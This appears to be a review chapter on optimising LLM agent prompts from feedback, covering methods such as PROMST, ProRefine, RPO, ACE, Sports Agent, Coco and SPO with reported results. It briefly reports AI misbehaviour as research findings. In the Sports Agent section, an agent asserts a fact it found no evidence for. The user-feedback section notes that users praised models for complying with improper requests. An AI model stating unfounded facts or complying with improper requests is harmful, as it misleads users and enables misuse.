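Finding the fault doesn't always show what to change. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cup of coffee. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional feedback, because it implies that the next cup should be cooler. A complaint that the temperature isn't quite right is non-directional, because the next cup might need to be hotter or cooler. A score out of ten contains even less information.

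Nie and colleagues first tested the idea on four functions with two inputs, where the right direction is known exactly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had ten steps to find the minimum. They saw their earlier guesses with the resulting values, and in some conditions also the slope, or only which input to change. Both models did better with feedback, and with the slope they ended up about as close to the minimum as ordinary gradient descent. The researchers had to avoid functions with a minimum at (0, 0), because the models guessed that point straight away.

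They then optimised a prompt for writing poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables in every line. A program counted the syllables and reported whether each line needed more or fewer. The software kept a new prompt only if its average score was at least as good as the old one's, so the scores could not fall much from one round to the next. The program that gave this feedback was also a complete checker, which a travel agent would not have.

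Nie and colleagues also tried the mathematical functions without any external direction. A language model looked at past guesses and their scores and suggested what change would have the largest effect. This synthetic feedback was less useful than the true slope but clearly better than none, and it still required a score for every guess.

### Rules that turn errors into feedback

In many agent tasks, a program can recognise a bad step without knowing what a good final result looks like. *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2024) uses a human-written rule for each type of error. For example, when a robot's action would cause a collision, the software inserts the action into a feedback template for collisions. Other templates cover responses in the wrong format, invalid actions, goals picked up in the wrong order, and agents that repeat themselves.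 Some error types apply to every task, so a new task needs only two to four of its own.

The run ends at the first error or when the task is complete. A language model summarises ten randomly chosen pieces of feedback, and an optimiser model uses the summary to write new prompts. It writes 20 in the first round and eight per parent prompt after that. The five best prompts become the parents of the next round. From the fourth round on, a small model trained to predict scores discards unpromising prompts before they are tested.

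Chen, Arkin and colleagues tested PROMST on 11 tasks, such as browsing websites and moving boxes with robots, and scored the agent by the share of sub-goals it completed. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, PROMST raised the average score from 0.13 with the original human-written prompt to 0.32, while PromptAgent, the strongest earlier method, reached 0.27. GPT-4 already had a perfect score on one task. On the other ten, it averaged 0.51 with the original prompt, 0.69 with PROMST and 0.61 with PromptAgent.

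The exact wording of the rules mattered little. On a task called BoxLift, prompts scored 0.90 with the original templates and 0.93 with paraphrased ones. The score fell to 0.87 without the rule about repetition, and to 0.73 when the templates left out the agent's response. The optimiser model evidently needs that response as well as the name of the error.

Rules like these would suit a travel agent. A rule could fire when the agent searches for the same flight three times, or when it puts the outward flight's number on the return journey, a mistake that rarely appeared in RePrompt's feedback. But such rules cover only diagnosis. PROMST still selected prompts by their task scores and stopped after three rounds without a better score. It also tested around 100 prompts per task, which requires a cheap, automatic way to score a run.

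### Revising the prompt during a single task

*ProRefine* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback to improve the answer to the current question, whereas in the methods so far it can only help later runs. A small model begins to answer a question and stops after ten tokens (word fragments). A larger model criticises the partial answer, and an optimiser model uses the criticism to revise the prompt for that question only. The small model then answers again with the new prompt and a limit of 20 tokens, then 30, and so on until the answer is complete or 25 rounds have passed.

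The small models were Llama versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B did the criticism and the rewriting. In the standard version, Llama 3.1 70B first judges the small model's ordinary answer, and revision begins only if it judges that answer wrong. Pandita and colleagues compared this with revising every answer, and with a perfect judge simulated with the reference answers. The table gives accuracies for two of the five sets of problems, GSM8K (school mathematics) and AQuA-RAT (algebra).

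| Problems and small model | Ordinary answer | Revise every answer | Revise if the judge objects | Revise if the answer is really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1B | 0.450 | 0.636 | 0.654 | 0.725 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 0.819 | 0.843 | 0.885 | 0.936 |
| AQuA-RAT, 3B | 0.563 | 0.343 | 0.551 | 0.598 |
| AQuA-RAT, 8B | 0.586 | 0.398 | 0.606 | 0.657 |

The gains on school mathematics are large, especially for the smallest model. But on algebra, revising every answer lowered the two larger models' scores by about 20 percentage points. Comments on partial answers can evidently ruin answers that would have been right, and the judge helped there mainly by leaving good answers unrevised. It also sometimes accepted wrong answers, which prevented their repair.

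ProRefine scored higher than TextGrad, which tunes a prompt on labelled examples, in 11 of 15 comparisons if we take the better of ProRefine's versions with and without a judge each time. The version with a judge scored higher in ten. The critic was far larger than the model it helped, so some of its comments may have in effect solved the problem. Pandita and colleagues stress that the critic has to be capable enough, and report mixed results with a smaller one. They also found that the prompt sometimes got worse after many revisions.

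This approach needs no reference answers at run time, but it makes extra calls for every question, and the agent learns nothing for the next one. A travel company, for example, would pay repeatedly to correct the same mistake.

### Reinforced Prompt Optimisation

*Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models*, by Hsien-Chin Lin and colleagues, combines per-turn comments with lasting changes to the prompt. The method, Reinforced Prompt Optimisation (RPO), targets agents that talk with a user over several turns. Each epoch has four stages:

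1. The agent holds conversations with a simulated or real user, using the current prompt.
2. A language model or a human expert comments on ten of them.
3. An optimiser model writes two new prompts based on the comments.
4. The software tries both on a validation set and keeps the one with the higher score.

Lin and colleagues compare two ways of commenting. In the whole-dialogue version, the feedback model reads a finished conversation and writes one comment. They call this Monte Carlo-style, after learning methods that wait for the end of an episode. In the per-turn version, the feedback model comments after each turn j, and its input consists of the turns so far and its own earlier comments:

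feedback_j = LLM(t₁, feedback₁, t₂, feedback₂, …, t_j)

Each comment has four parts: a reason, the emotion the user would probably feel on seeing the reply, the state of the task (in progress, success or failure), and advice on how to improve. The feedback model picks the emotion from a list of seven that includes neutral, dissatisfied and satisfied. It then combines the comments on each conversation into a summary, and the summaries into one piece of feedback for the epoch.

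In one example, a user wants to travel from Peterborough to Cambridge on Tuesday, but the agent searches the database for Sunday and finds no trains. Commenting on that turn, the feedback model identifies the wrong day, predicts that the user will be unhappy and advises the agent to handle the request properly. The summary of the conversation then includes a recommendation to update the query whenever the user mentions a day. After eight epochs, the prompt contains a general instruction to update the day, time, number of people, location and price range after every turn.

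The whole-dialogue feedback that Lin and colleagues print for comparison is shorter and mostly concerns conversational manners. Its suggestions are to stop asking the same question, stop repeating the user's request and offer alternatives. These are reasonable, but none of them addresses the wrong details that queries can contain.

### A loose use of temporal differences

Lin and colleagues describe the per-turn comments as inspired by temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards by trial and error. They give its usual formula:

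δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the immediate reward at step t, V(s) estimates the future reward from situation s, and γ sets how much future reward counts. δ_t measures how much better or worse things went than expected. Suppose an agent has a 0.8 chance of booking the right train, then searches for the wrong day. Its chance drops to 0.3, and the user's irritation counts as an immediate reward of −0.1. With γ = 1, δ_t is −0.1 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.6, which puts a large share of the blame on that turn.

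In RPO, the predicted emotion stands in for r and the forecast of success stands in for V. The forecasts are in words, and the software never calculates δ from them. The feedback model also doesn't learn to forecast better over time. The formula supports the general idea of judging a turn by both its immediate effect and its effect on the user's chances of success, but it does not give RPO the mathematical properties of temporal-difference learning.

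*TRACE* (2026), a method for training weights, calculates the change in estimated value at every turn. These changes add up to the difference between the start and the end of the run, so an agent can't earn extra credit with turns that achieve nothing. RPO's comments can't be summed this way. A rambling ten-turn conversation produces ten comments, and the summary may emphasise whatever they repeat most often.

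### Rereading earlier prompts

RPO also adds a form of experience replay, the reinforcement learning technique of storing past interactions and learning from them again. A basic optimiser model sees only the current prompt and the feedback on it. With replay, it also sees every earlier prompt and the feedback on each, so it can detect that an instruction it is about to add received negative feedback two epochs ago. Unlike the optimiser model in OPRO, it does not see the prompts' scores.

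The optimiser model must keep each new prompt within 512 tokens. This prevents the steady growth seen with RePrompt and forces the model to drop or merge old instructions. The booking agent's original prompt told it not to guess query values. The final prompt keeps a version of that rule, but it also tells the agent to return similar results if there is no exact match, which could easily encourage guessing.

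The optimiser model also wrote some instructions that make no sense. After eight epochs with whole-dialogue feedback, one prompt told the booking agent to "Refine your actions through Temporal Difference learning". The agent cannot learn between conversations, so it could not do this. The instruction stayed in the prompt even though the software tested candidate prompts in every epoch.

### Results on text-to-SQL

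Lin and colleagues used text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a database query. They chose it because, of the six tasks Laban and Hayashi studied, performance dropped most on this one when the request came in pieces. They ran five epochs with five models as the agent and measured functional accuracy, the share of queries that retrieve the right information.

| Model acting as the agent | Request in pieces, original prompt | Request in pieces, after RPO with replay | Relative gain | Complete request at the start |
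|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.402 | 0.528 | 31% | 0.893 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.514 | 0.607 | 18% | 0.841 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.206 | 0.383 | 86% | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.224 | 0.467 | 108% | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.318 | 0.402 | 26% | 0.748 |
| Mean of the five | 0.333 | 0.477 | 43% | 0.743 |

Lin and colleagues report an improvement of 54.2%, which is the average of the five relative gains and gives a lot of weight to the two models that started lowest. The mean rose from 0.333 to 0.477, an increase of about 43%. Both figures are correct, but 43% better describes how many more queries were right.

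RPO closed about a third of the gap between the split request and the complete one, but the improvement varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B got close to its own ceiling of 0.505, while GPT-4o mini remained far below its ceiling. Llama 3.1 70B did worse with its optimised prompt than the much smaller 8B model, although it is far better when it has the complete request. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that retraining can largely close the gap, using only the model's own answers to complete requests as training targets. However, many developers can't retrain the model they use, and a prompt is easier to change.

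Whole-dialogue feedback raised the mean from 0.333 to 0.388, and per-turn feedback raised it to 0.408. Adding replay to per-turn feedback raised it to 0.477, more than three times the gain from switching from whole-dialogue to per-turn feedback. Lin and colleagues did not report results for whole-dialogue feedback with replay, so it is unclear whether the best result depended on per-turn feedback.

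### Task dialogue and medical questions

In the second task, the agent helped simulated users find and book hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions. The users' goals came from MultiWOZ, a standard collection of conversations between people, and a rule-based program checked whether each user's goal was met. The agent always used GPT-4o mini, but Lin and colleagues tried the same five models as before for writing the feedback and the new prompts.

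The original prompt succeeded in 42.0% of conversations, and RPO with replay reached an average of 61.9% after eight epochs. Results were similar across the five feedback models, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a strong optimiser model. Whole-dialogue feedback reached 56.5% and per-turn feedback without replay 57.5%, a difference well within the reported margins of error. Here too, most of the advantage of RPO with replay over whole-dialogue feedback came from replay.

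The medical experiment replaced the feedback model with a doctor who had degrees in general and traditional Chinese medicine. In each of three epochs, the doctor commented on ten conversations in which GPT-4o mini answered a simulated patient's questions. Three experts then compared the resulting system with others on 90 conversations in each field, judging safety, professionalism and fluency.

In general medicine, the experts preferred RPO's answers to those of HuatuoGPT-II, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical data, 86.7% of the time. That rate fell by 41% in traditional Chinese medicine. Lin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a prompt can bring out knowledge the model acquired in training but can't supply what is missing. RPO and HuatuoGPT-II use different underlying models, so much of the 86.7% may reflect GPT-4o mini's general ability rather than the edits to its prompt.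 The experts also preferred RPO's answers to those of GPT-4o mini with its original prompt, which is a more informative comparison.

The medical results show that RPO can make use of a small amount of expert time, since the doctor reviewed only 30 conversations in each three-epoch run. The feedback came from someone who knew the right answers, as did the graduate students' corrections in RePrompt's PDDL experiment.

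### Which parts of the feedback helped

Lin and colleagues ran further tests on the booking agent, with four training runs per setting and 100 conversations to evaluate each. Per-turn feedback made progress faster and more evenly than whole-dialogue feedback in the early epochs, but the two ended up at a similar level. This suggests that, at least in this task, commenting on single turns saves epochs but may not lead to a better final prompt. Saving epochs could still matter a lot when the agent is slow or expensive to run.

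Comments that gave both a reason and a forecast of success also did better than comments with only one of these, and adding the predicted emotion gave the best result. The emotion is a guess about a simulated user, so this doesn't show that the feedback model can predict how real people feel. Predicting the emotion may help because it prompts the model to look at each reply from the user's side.

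A further test varied the information that the feedback model received. Performance was best when it saw both the agent's database queries and the user's goal, a plain description of everything the user wanted. In the simulation, the goal serves as the simulated user's instructions, and seeing it lets the feedback model spot a wrong assumption before the user has corrected it. Any deployed agent can record its queries, but a real traveller never provides such a description of their goal, and often doesn't have one.

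### How much ground truth was left

The software also gave the feedback model the outcome of each conversation, success or failure, before the model summarised it. The model wrote only its comments on single turns without this information, and it could still use the user's goal when writing them.

RPO reduced the need for full ground truth in diagnosis, but selection relied completely on the checker. In every epoch, the software chose between the two new prompts by their scores on the validation set, which came from automatic measures for text-to-SQL and booking and from human experts for medicine. It did not compare the winner with the prompt it replaced, so an epoch could make the agent worse. The number of epochs was fixed in advance. The booking agent's results settled after about three epochs and 300 conversations. The feedback model reads only ten conversations per epoch, so most of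 the others were presumably used to score prompts.

Lin and colleagues tested how much the outcomes mattered by flipping 20%, 40% or 60% of them between success and failure. The results stayed close to normal up to 40% and got worse at 60%. They attribute this robustness to the turn-level comments, which do not depend on the outcomes.

If an agent succeeds at rate p and a share q of the outcomes is flipped, the measured rate is q + p(1 − 2q). When q is 40%, two prompts that succeed 50% and 60% of the time have measured rates of 50% and 52% on average. With 100 conversations per prompt, chance alone typically shifts each score by about five points, so choosing between the prompts would be close to random. When q is 60%, the worse prompt scores higher on average.

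Lin and colleagues do not make clear whether the flipped outcomes also affected the validation scores. If so, the result at 40% is impressive, because the comments must have improved the agent with almost no help from selection. If only the feedback model saw the flipped outcomes, accurate selection may have made up for the misleading feedback. Lin and colleagues also did not test a rate of 50%, at which the outcomes contain no information. That rate is the closest match to an agent whose successes nobody records.

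## Updating instructions from the logs of agents in use

RPO's developers could repeat their simulated conversations with a new prompt, but the conversations in the log of an agent in use happened only once. If a traveller complained about a hotel, nobody can find out how that traveller would have replied to an agent with a better prompt.

The tasks users give an agent also change. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) describes a live chat service for sports statistics in mainland China, where questions about player transactions rose from 3.4% of queries during the playoffs to 32.1% in the offseason. Over eight weeks with a largely unchanged configuration, weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75%. A test set from the playoffs would have contained few questions about transactions, which soon became the most popular topic.

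Few users rate the answers they receive, so the software has to infer their opinion from what they do next.

### How informative users' replies are

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of chat logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, and WildChat from a free service that kept the conversations. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying what to change, and asking for a missing detail.

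Such feedback is common, appearing in 43 of 74 second messages from LMSYS users and 30 of 34 from WildChat users. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. Software does not detect it reliably. GPT-4o mini caught 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. Newer models may well do better. But the labels cover only messages that users wrote, so they miss people who left after the first answer.

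An optimiser that reinforced whatever users praised would also reinforce compliance with improper requests. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for not refusing such requests, and in both collections the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better answer. GPT-4o mini answered LMSYS requests that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. A reward model, which scores answers, preferred the version written with the complaint 48% of the time when given the complaint, and only 19% when not. They also trained two small models on answers written with the complaint. Compared with models trained on answers written without it, these scored better in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but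 worse in all four on WildBench, whose requests are longer and harder.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) disputes that this makes user feedback a poor signal. Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in good answers and wrote the feedback a user might give. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command so that the command deleted every user account, not just the inactive ones. A model then tried to improve the faulty answer with or without the feedback.

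| Model revising the answer | Planted errors, without feedback | Planted errors, with feedback | Real complaints, without feedback | Real complaints, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

The percentages are the share of answers in which the revision fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3 8B. The same failure to recognise fixes could explain part of Liu and colleagues' 19%.

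The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. Human annotators largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed a planted error (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but for real complaints the kappa was only 0.24. The verdicts on real complaints also depended on whether the revision did what the user had asked, which favours a model that has read the request. Users' corrections evidently contain useful information, but how much they help in ordinary chats is still uncertain.

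None of these experiments edited a prompt. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also uses users' follow-up messages, but to train the model's weights. An instruction in a shared prompt affects every later user, so the software must also decide whether a complaint applies to anyone else. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, other people asking for pasta should not get vegan recipes. Gemini 3 Flash judged that 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, so by this estimate about half of it should stay out of a shared prompt. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of the model's verdicts.

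*MindMemOS* (2026), Huawei's memory system for agents, sorts corrections by whether they apply to the current task, to a certain kind of situation, or in the long term. It would not store a correction for the current task, such as "No flights before nine this time", as a new memory. It stores corrections for a certain kind of situation together with the conditions under which they apply. A language model then decides whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing.

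### Rewriting the prompt or keeping a list

To store a lesson, the software can either have a model rewrite the whole prompt, as RePrompt and RPO do, or keep a list of separate entries and change one at a time.

*MetaReflection* (2024) is an early method for turning past reflections, like those in Reflexion, into instructions for later tasks. It starts with no rules, then builds and improves a set of them over small batches of training tasks. It also uses validation tasks, and each run's final state marks the task as correctly or incorrectly completed, so the method relies on a checker.

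In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how rewriting can fail. They tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites its collected notes after each task, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps the notes contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no notes. The researchers call this context collapse, and they built their own method, ACE, to avoid it.

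### How ACE works

ACE keeps its lessons in a list that it calls a playbook. Each entry has an identifier, two counters for how often it helped or harmed, and a short text, such as a strategy or a common mistake. A travel agent's playbook might contain an entry saying that the hotel tool gives prices per room, so a family of four may have to pay twice. One update has five steps:

1. The generator, which is the agent itself, attempts a task with the current playbook and marks the entries that were useful or misleading.
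2. The reflector examines the record of the attempt, and the reference answer if there is one, and extracts lessons from what worked and what failed. It can refine these lessons over several rounds.
3. The curator turns the lessons into a small set of new or changed entries.
4. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook. It appends new entries and updates existing ones, including their counters.
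5. A clean-up step compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates. It can run after every update or only when the playbook gets too long.

All three roles can use the same model. The curator never rewrites the full playbook, so a poor response from it can add a bad entry but cannot erase good ones. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, the agent completed 63.7% without ACE, 67.3% when ACE rewrote the playbook each time, and 76.2% when ACE stored lessons as separate entries. Most of the gain therefore came from how ACE stored the lessons.

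ACE can run offline, with up to five passes through a training set before the agent goes into use. It can also run online, where the agent attempts each new task once and ACE updates the playbook afterwards. The online mode is closer to learning from logs, although the benchmark's tasks have clear instructions and no users who could complain about the results.

### ACE with and without labels

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran ACE both with and without showing the reflector the ground truth. The table gives results with DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role. In FiNER, the model assigns one of 139 labels to items in financial documents, and in Formula it does calculations with financial data.

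| Benchmark | Unaided model or agent | Offline, with labels | Offline, without labels | Online, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (average of four measures) | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 67.3 |

Without ground-truth labels, the method still performed very well on AppWorld. The agent runs code at each step and sees whether it worked, so the reflector gets plenty of accurate feedback even without a success signal for the whole task. On FiNER, nearly all of the offline gain disappeared, and the online version did worse than the model with no playbook. That task gives no feedback when the model assigns a wrong label, so the reflector has only the model's own reasoning to examine.

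ACE kept most of its gain on Formula without ground-truth labels, which is harder to explain because Formula also has no program that reports errors. A model may be able to spot a slip in a calculation by rereading it, but when the task is to choose a label, two similar ones can both look right. The result also depends on the model. With GPT-5.1, the offline gain on Formula fell from 11.5 points with ground-truth labels to 3.5 without them.

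Without labels, ACE scored below the unaided model in only one test, FiNER with DeepSeek-V3.1. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites all its notes, scored below the unaided model in every financial test without labels, across four models. Keeping lessons as separate entries, as ACE does, therefore seems to limit the damage from mistaken ones.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested how ACE handles bad lessons on FiNER, using an offline version that otherwise had labels. They told the reflector to give deliberately harmful advice at regular intervals. Accuracy was 76.1% with harmful advice at every fifth step, compared with 78.3% without any. With harmful advice at every step, it fell to 66.7%, close to the 67.3% that the online version reached with no labels and no harmful advice. The test shows that ACE can tolerate occasional bad lessons among good ones. But a reflector without labels might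 repeat the same mistake, which is a different problem from occasional bad advice.

ACE doesn't check whether a new playbook is better than the old one before adopting it. This is one reason it needed far fewer runs than GEPA. Developers have to choose its limits on rounds and epochs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared one, three, five and ten rounds of reflection on AppWorld's test tasks, and five did best. All four settings beat the unaided agent by at least eight points, so a developer who guessed among them would still have gained a lot on that benchmark. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's fixed sequence of roles as one of many possible procedures and searches for better ones. It needed 4.8 times fewer runs than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy.

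### Sports Agent: when a failure justifies a change

Sports Agent updates its instructions from records of real use, without relying on users to point out errors. A language model extracts the factual claims from an answer and compares them with the tool results in the record. For suspected factual errors, the system checks the facts against several online sources, then asks the same question again in new sessions to see whether the error recurs.

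Chen, Lin and colleagues require several cases before changing the instructions, because a single failure might come from chance or bad data. The software turns each failure into a proposed repair that specifies the faulty part, the change needed and the supporting cases. It groups similar proposals and makes an edit only when a group has enough distinct cases, which may take several days of logs. A change to the main prompt needs cases from several types of question, because every later answer will use that prompt. Groups that stay too small eventually expire.

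One error shows how the system identifies the part at fault. The agent said that Kobe Bryant had 920 career regular-season wins, but he had 836. Because of a wrong filter, the database query had included 84 wins in games he did not play. The agent's instructions already contained the rule about counting only games played, so the system diagnosed a failure to follow a rule. It recommended more training data for the model that writes the queries, since repeating the rule would probably not help.

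In the second case, the agent ranked players by career field-goal percentage. The usual minimum for this list is 2,000 shots made, but its query required 2,000 shots attempted, which put the wrong player first. The instructions had never mentioned the minimum, so the repair was to add it to a skill, a set of specialised instructions that the agent loads for certain questions. The system can also conclude that the agent failed to load the right skill or that a skill misled it, and each diagnosis leads to a different kind of edit.

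This separation would have been useful in RePrompt, whose optimiser model kept adding instructions about the budget to a prompt that already had one.

### Accepting an update and removing old rules

Before an edit goes into use, a separate model checks it for unsupported rules and for details copied from individual cases. The software then runs the old and new versions on questions that the edit should fix and on others whose answers it should not change. It combines the edits that pass and tests the result on questions that were not used to write them. The new version replaces the old one only if its score rises by more than the normal noise in the evaluation.

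One such edit changed a prompt that let the agent answer without searching when it believed it knew the answer. Failures on several kinds of question had the same cause. In one, the agent found no information on whether James Harden had travelled with his team and then stated that he had not. The new prompt required the agent to search before giving any factual answer and to admit when information was missing. The average score on held-out questions rose from 65.3 to 71.1. A second edit added an instruction to include playoff games in overall career statistics, and raised the score on the relevant questions by 9.3 points.

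The system also removes rules. It looks for entries that overlap and for entries with lasting evidence of harm, then merges or retires them. It deactivates rules that the agent hasn't used for a long time but does not delete them, since a rare question may still need them. A shorter version has to meet a looser standard than an edit:

score(shorter version) ≥ score(current version) − ε

Here ε is the largest loss the developers accept, which by default equals the noise threshold. If the threshold is one point and the agent scores 80, an edit has to score above 81, but a shortened set of instructions can replace the current one with a score of 79. Without this difference, almost no clean-up would pass and the instructions would keep growing. But each clean-up starts from the latest version, so several in a row could each lose up to a point and still pass.

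### Measured effects

Chen, Lin and colleagues scored 30 successive versions of the instructions on one fixed test set. The score rose from 78.2 to 89.0, with a peak of 89.5 at version 19. Several versions scored lower than the one before, even though each had passed the checks.

They also compared the original system with the evolved one on 500 questions. Factual correctness, scored by a language model, rose from 75.8 to 86.3, and average response time fell from 26.4 to 15.5 seconds. The evolved system had both new instructions and a retrained query-writing model, so the effect of the instructions alone is unclear. Average answer length rose from 241 to 622 characters. Chen, Lin and colleagues treat this as a sign of richer answers, but some of the added text may be padding.

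The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit also rose. In October it was 2.39 times as high as in July, when the original system was in use. Chen, Lin and colleagues caution that the two months fall in different parts of the sports calendar, and a new season would attract fans regardless of the instructions.

Sports Agent shows that a production system can learn from its own logs, but most sports statistics have a right answer that software can look up. Diagnosis and selection both used these lookups. A travel company could check prices and flight numbers the same way, but not whether a family would enjoy the trip.

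### Coco: learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and offers help without being asked. It has to learn when each user wants help. Coco counts a suggestion as well timed if the user engages with it and badly timed if the user rejects it.

These two signals alone would teach Coco to keep quiet, because a user cannot reject a suggestion that Coco never makes. A language model therefore also searches the record for moments when Coco made no suggestion and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. Coco counts these as missed opportunities. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are guesses about what the user wanted.

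For every wrong decision, the model writes what Coco should have done. Coco then updates a list of short instructions, following ACE. It uses the current list to predict the right decision for past moments. A reflection step compares the wrong predictions with correct ones from around the same time and turns the differences into rules. When one author used Coco, the rules became more specific over a week. By the second day, a visible "TODO" was a cue to offer help. By the fifth, Coco was to help if the user was filling in the item and stay silent if the user was only scrolling past it.

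Shao and colleagues tested this on simulated users with four different attitudes to help. They measured F1, which combines the share of Coco's offers that the user wanted with the share of moments the user wanted help and Coco offered it, with a maximum of 1. With the small model Qwen-3.5-9B, the learned instructions raised the average F1 from 0.19 to 0.48. Nearly all of the gain came from the two users who wanted a lot of help, whose scores rose from 0.04 to 0.52 and from 0.14 to 0.81. The score for the user who wanted help only when stuck stayed at 0.39. Coco had mostly learned to offer help more often, which suited some users much better than others, and false alarms rose from 5% to 25%.

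Ten people then used Coco for a week on their own computers, and the average F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.52. Six of them received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six did later. The study had no control group, and F1 counts a missed opportunity only when a user asks for help. For example, if Coco makes four good offers and four bad ones, and the user asks for help four more times, its F1 is 0.50. If the user stops asking, F1 rises to 0.67 even though Coco has not improved.

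Whether a user accepts or rejects an agent's offer of help is good evidence about its timing, since timing is a matter of what the user wants. It is much weaker evidence that the help was correct, because a traveller may accept a plan with the wrong flight number.

### PromptOps: a stream of feedback that always arrives

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studies how to keep an LLM judge's prompt up to date as conversations change. The judge scores customer-service chats for bias, toxicity and unsuitable personalisation. The software decides when to update the prompt, which past cases to use and which optimiser to run, with GEPA among the options. Repeated updates could restore the judge's agreement with people after a deliberate shift in the data, but no optimiser or schedule was best in every setting.

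The feedback in these experiments came from a dataset. For each of the 500 conversation turns in a stream, the software received the average of three human scores. Kleinkop and colleagues call this feedback oracle-like and say it leaves out the sparsity, delay, noise, disagreement and cost of feedback from real users.

These omissions could change the results considerably. The standard schedule updates the prompt after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 turns. If only one turn in 50 received a rating, the software would probably have no ratings for the first update and about eight for the last, and it would have to split those eight between writing new prompts and choosing among them. Late ratings would also delay the alternative schedule, which starts an update when recent errors exceed a limit, because the software can't count an error until somebody reports it. A thumbs-down wouldn't identify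 the correct score on the judge's five-point scale. PromptOps therefore shows that regular updates can work with a steady supply of accurate labels, but not how few or how unreliable those labels can be.

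## Choosing between prompts without scores

PromptOps had a human score for every conversation turn, so its software could measure which prompt did better. Suppose a travel company has no scores and must choose between its agent's current prompt and a rewritten one that tells the agent to divide up the budget first.

The company could accept every edit, as RePrompt and ACE do. This takes no extra work and works well if most edits help, but they may not. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for questions about which person a pronoun refers to, without showing it the answers. Only 32% to 47% of the rewrites beat the prompt they started from, and on average they lowered accuracy by about three to five points.

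Another option is to have a language model judge score each output against written criteria, such as whether the plan fits the budget and whether every hotel allows pets. The company then keeps the prompt with the higher average score. But language models use rating scales inconsistently, and a judge that gives four out of five to every sensible-looking plan cannot show which prompt is better.

The judge could instead read two plans for the same request and pick the better one, which requires no scale. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, tried both approaches on 50 candidate prompts for answering search-engine questions. Choosing by comparison found a better prompt than choosing by score in seven of eight combinations of task and judge model. Comparing all 1,225 pairs of 50 prompts would take a lot of computation, so their method, PDO, uses the results so far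 to decide which pair to compare next.

### Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization

The simplest method of this kind keeps one prompt and challenges it repeatedly. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (SPO), start with a basic prompt and three questions without answers, and run the prompt on them. Each round then has four steps:

1. An optimiser model reads the current best prompt, its outputs and a short list of requirements. It notes the outputs' drawbacks and writes a new prompt.
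2. The model that does the task answers the three questions with the new prompt.
3. A judge reads the requirements and both sets of answers, writes a short analysis and picks one set. It does this four times, with the order of the two sets randomised.
4. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the software discards it.

After ten rounds, SPO returns the surviving prompt. Each round takes eight model calls: one to write the prompt, three to answer the questions and four to judge. The judge's preference only determines which prompt and outputs the optimiser model reads next, and SPO does not use the judge's reasons in the next edit.

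Xiang and colleagues tested SPO on five sets of questions with known answers, covering graduate-level science, mathematics, fact-checking, pronouns, and whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. GPT-4o mini answered the questions and judged the answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts. SPO's reported average was 66.9% (the five printed scores average 67.2%), compared with 63.8% for its starting prompt, which asks the model to think step by step. OPRO, the best of five methods that used reference answers, averaged 66.6%. With test sets of 150 to 461 questions, the gap between SPO and OPRO could easily be luck, but SPO cost 15 cents per dataset, compared with $2.71 to $13.14 for the five methods that used reference answers.

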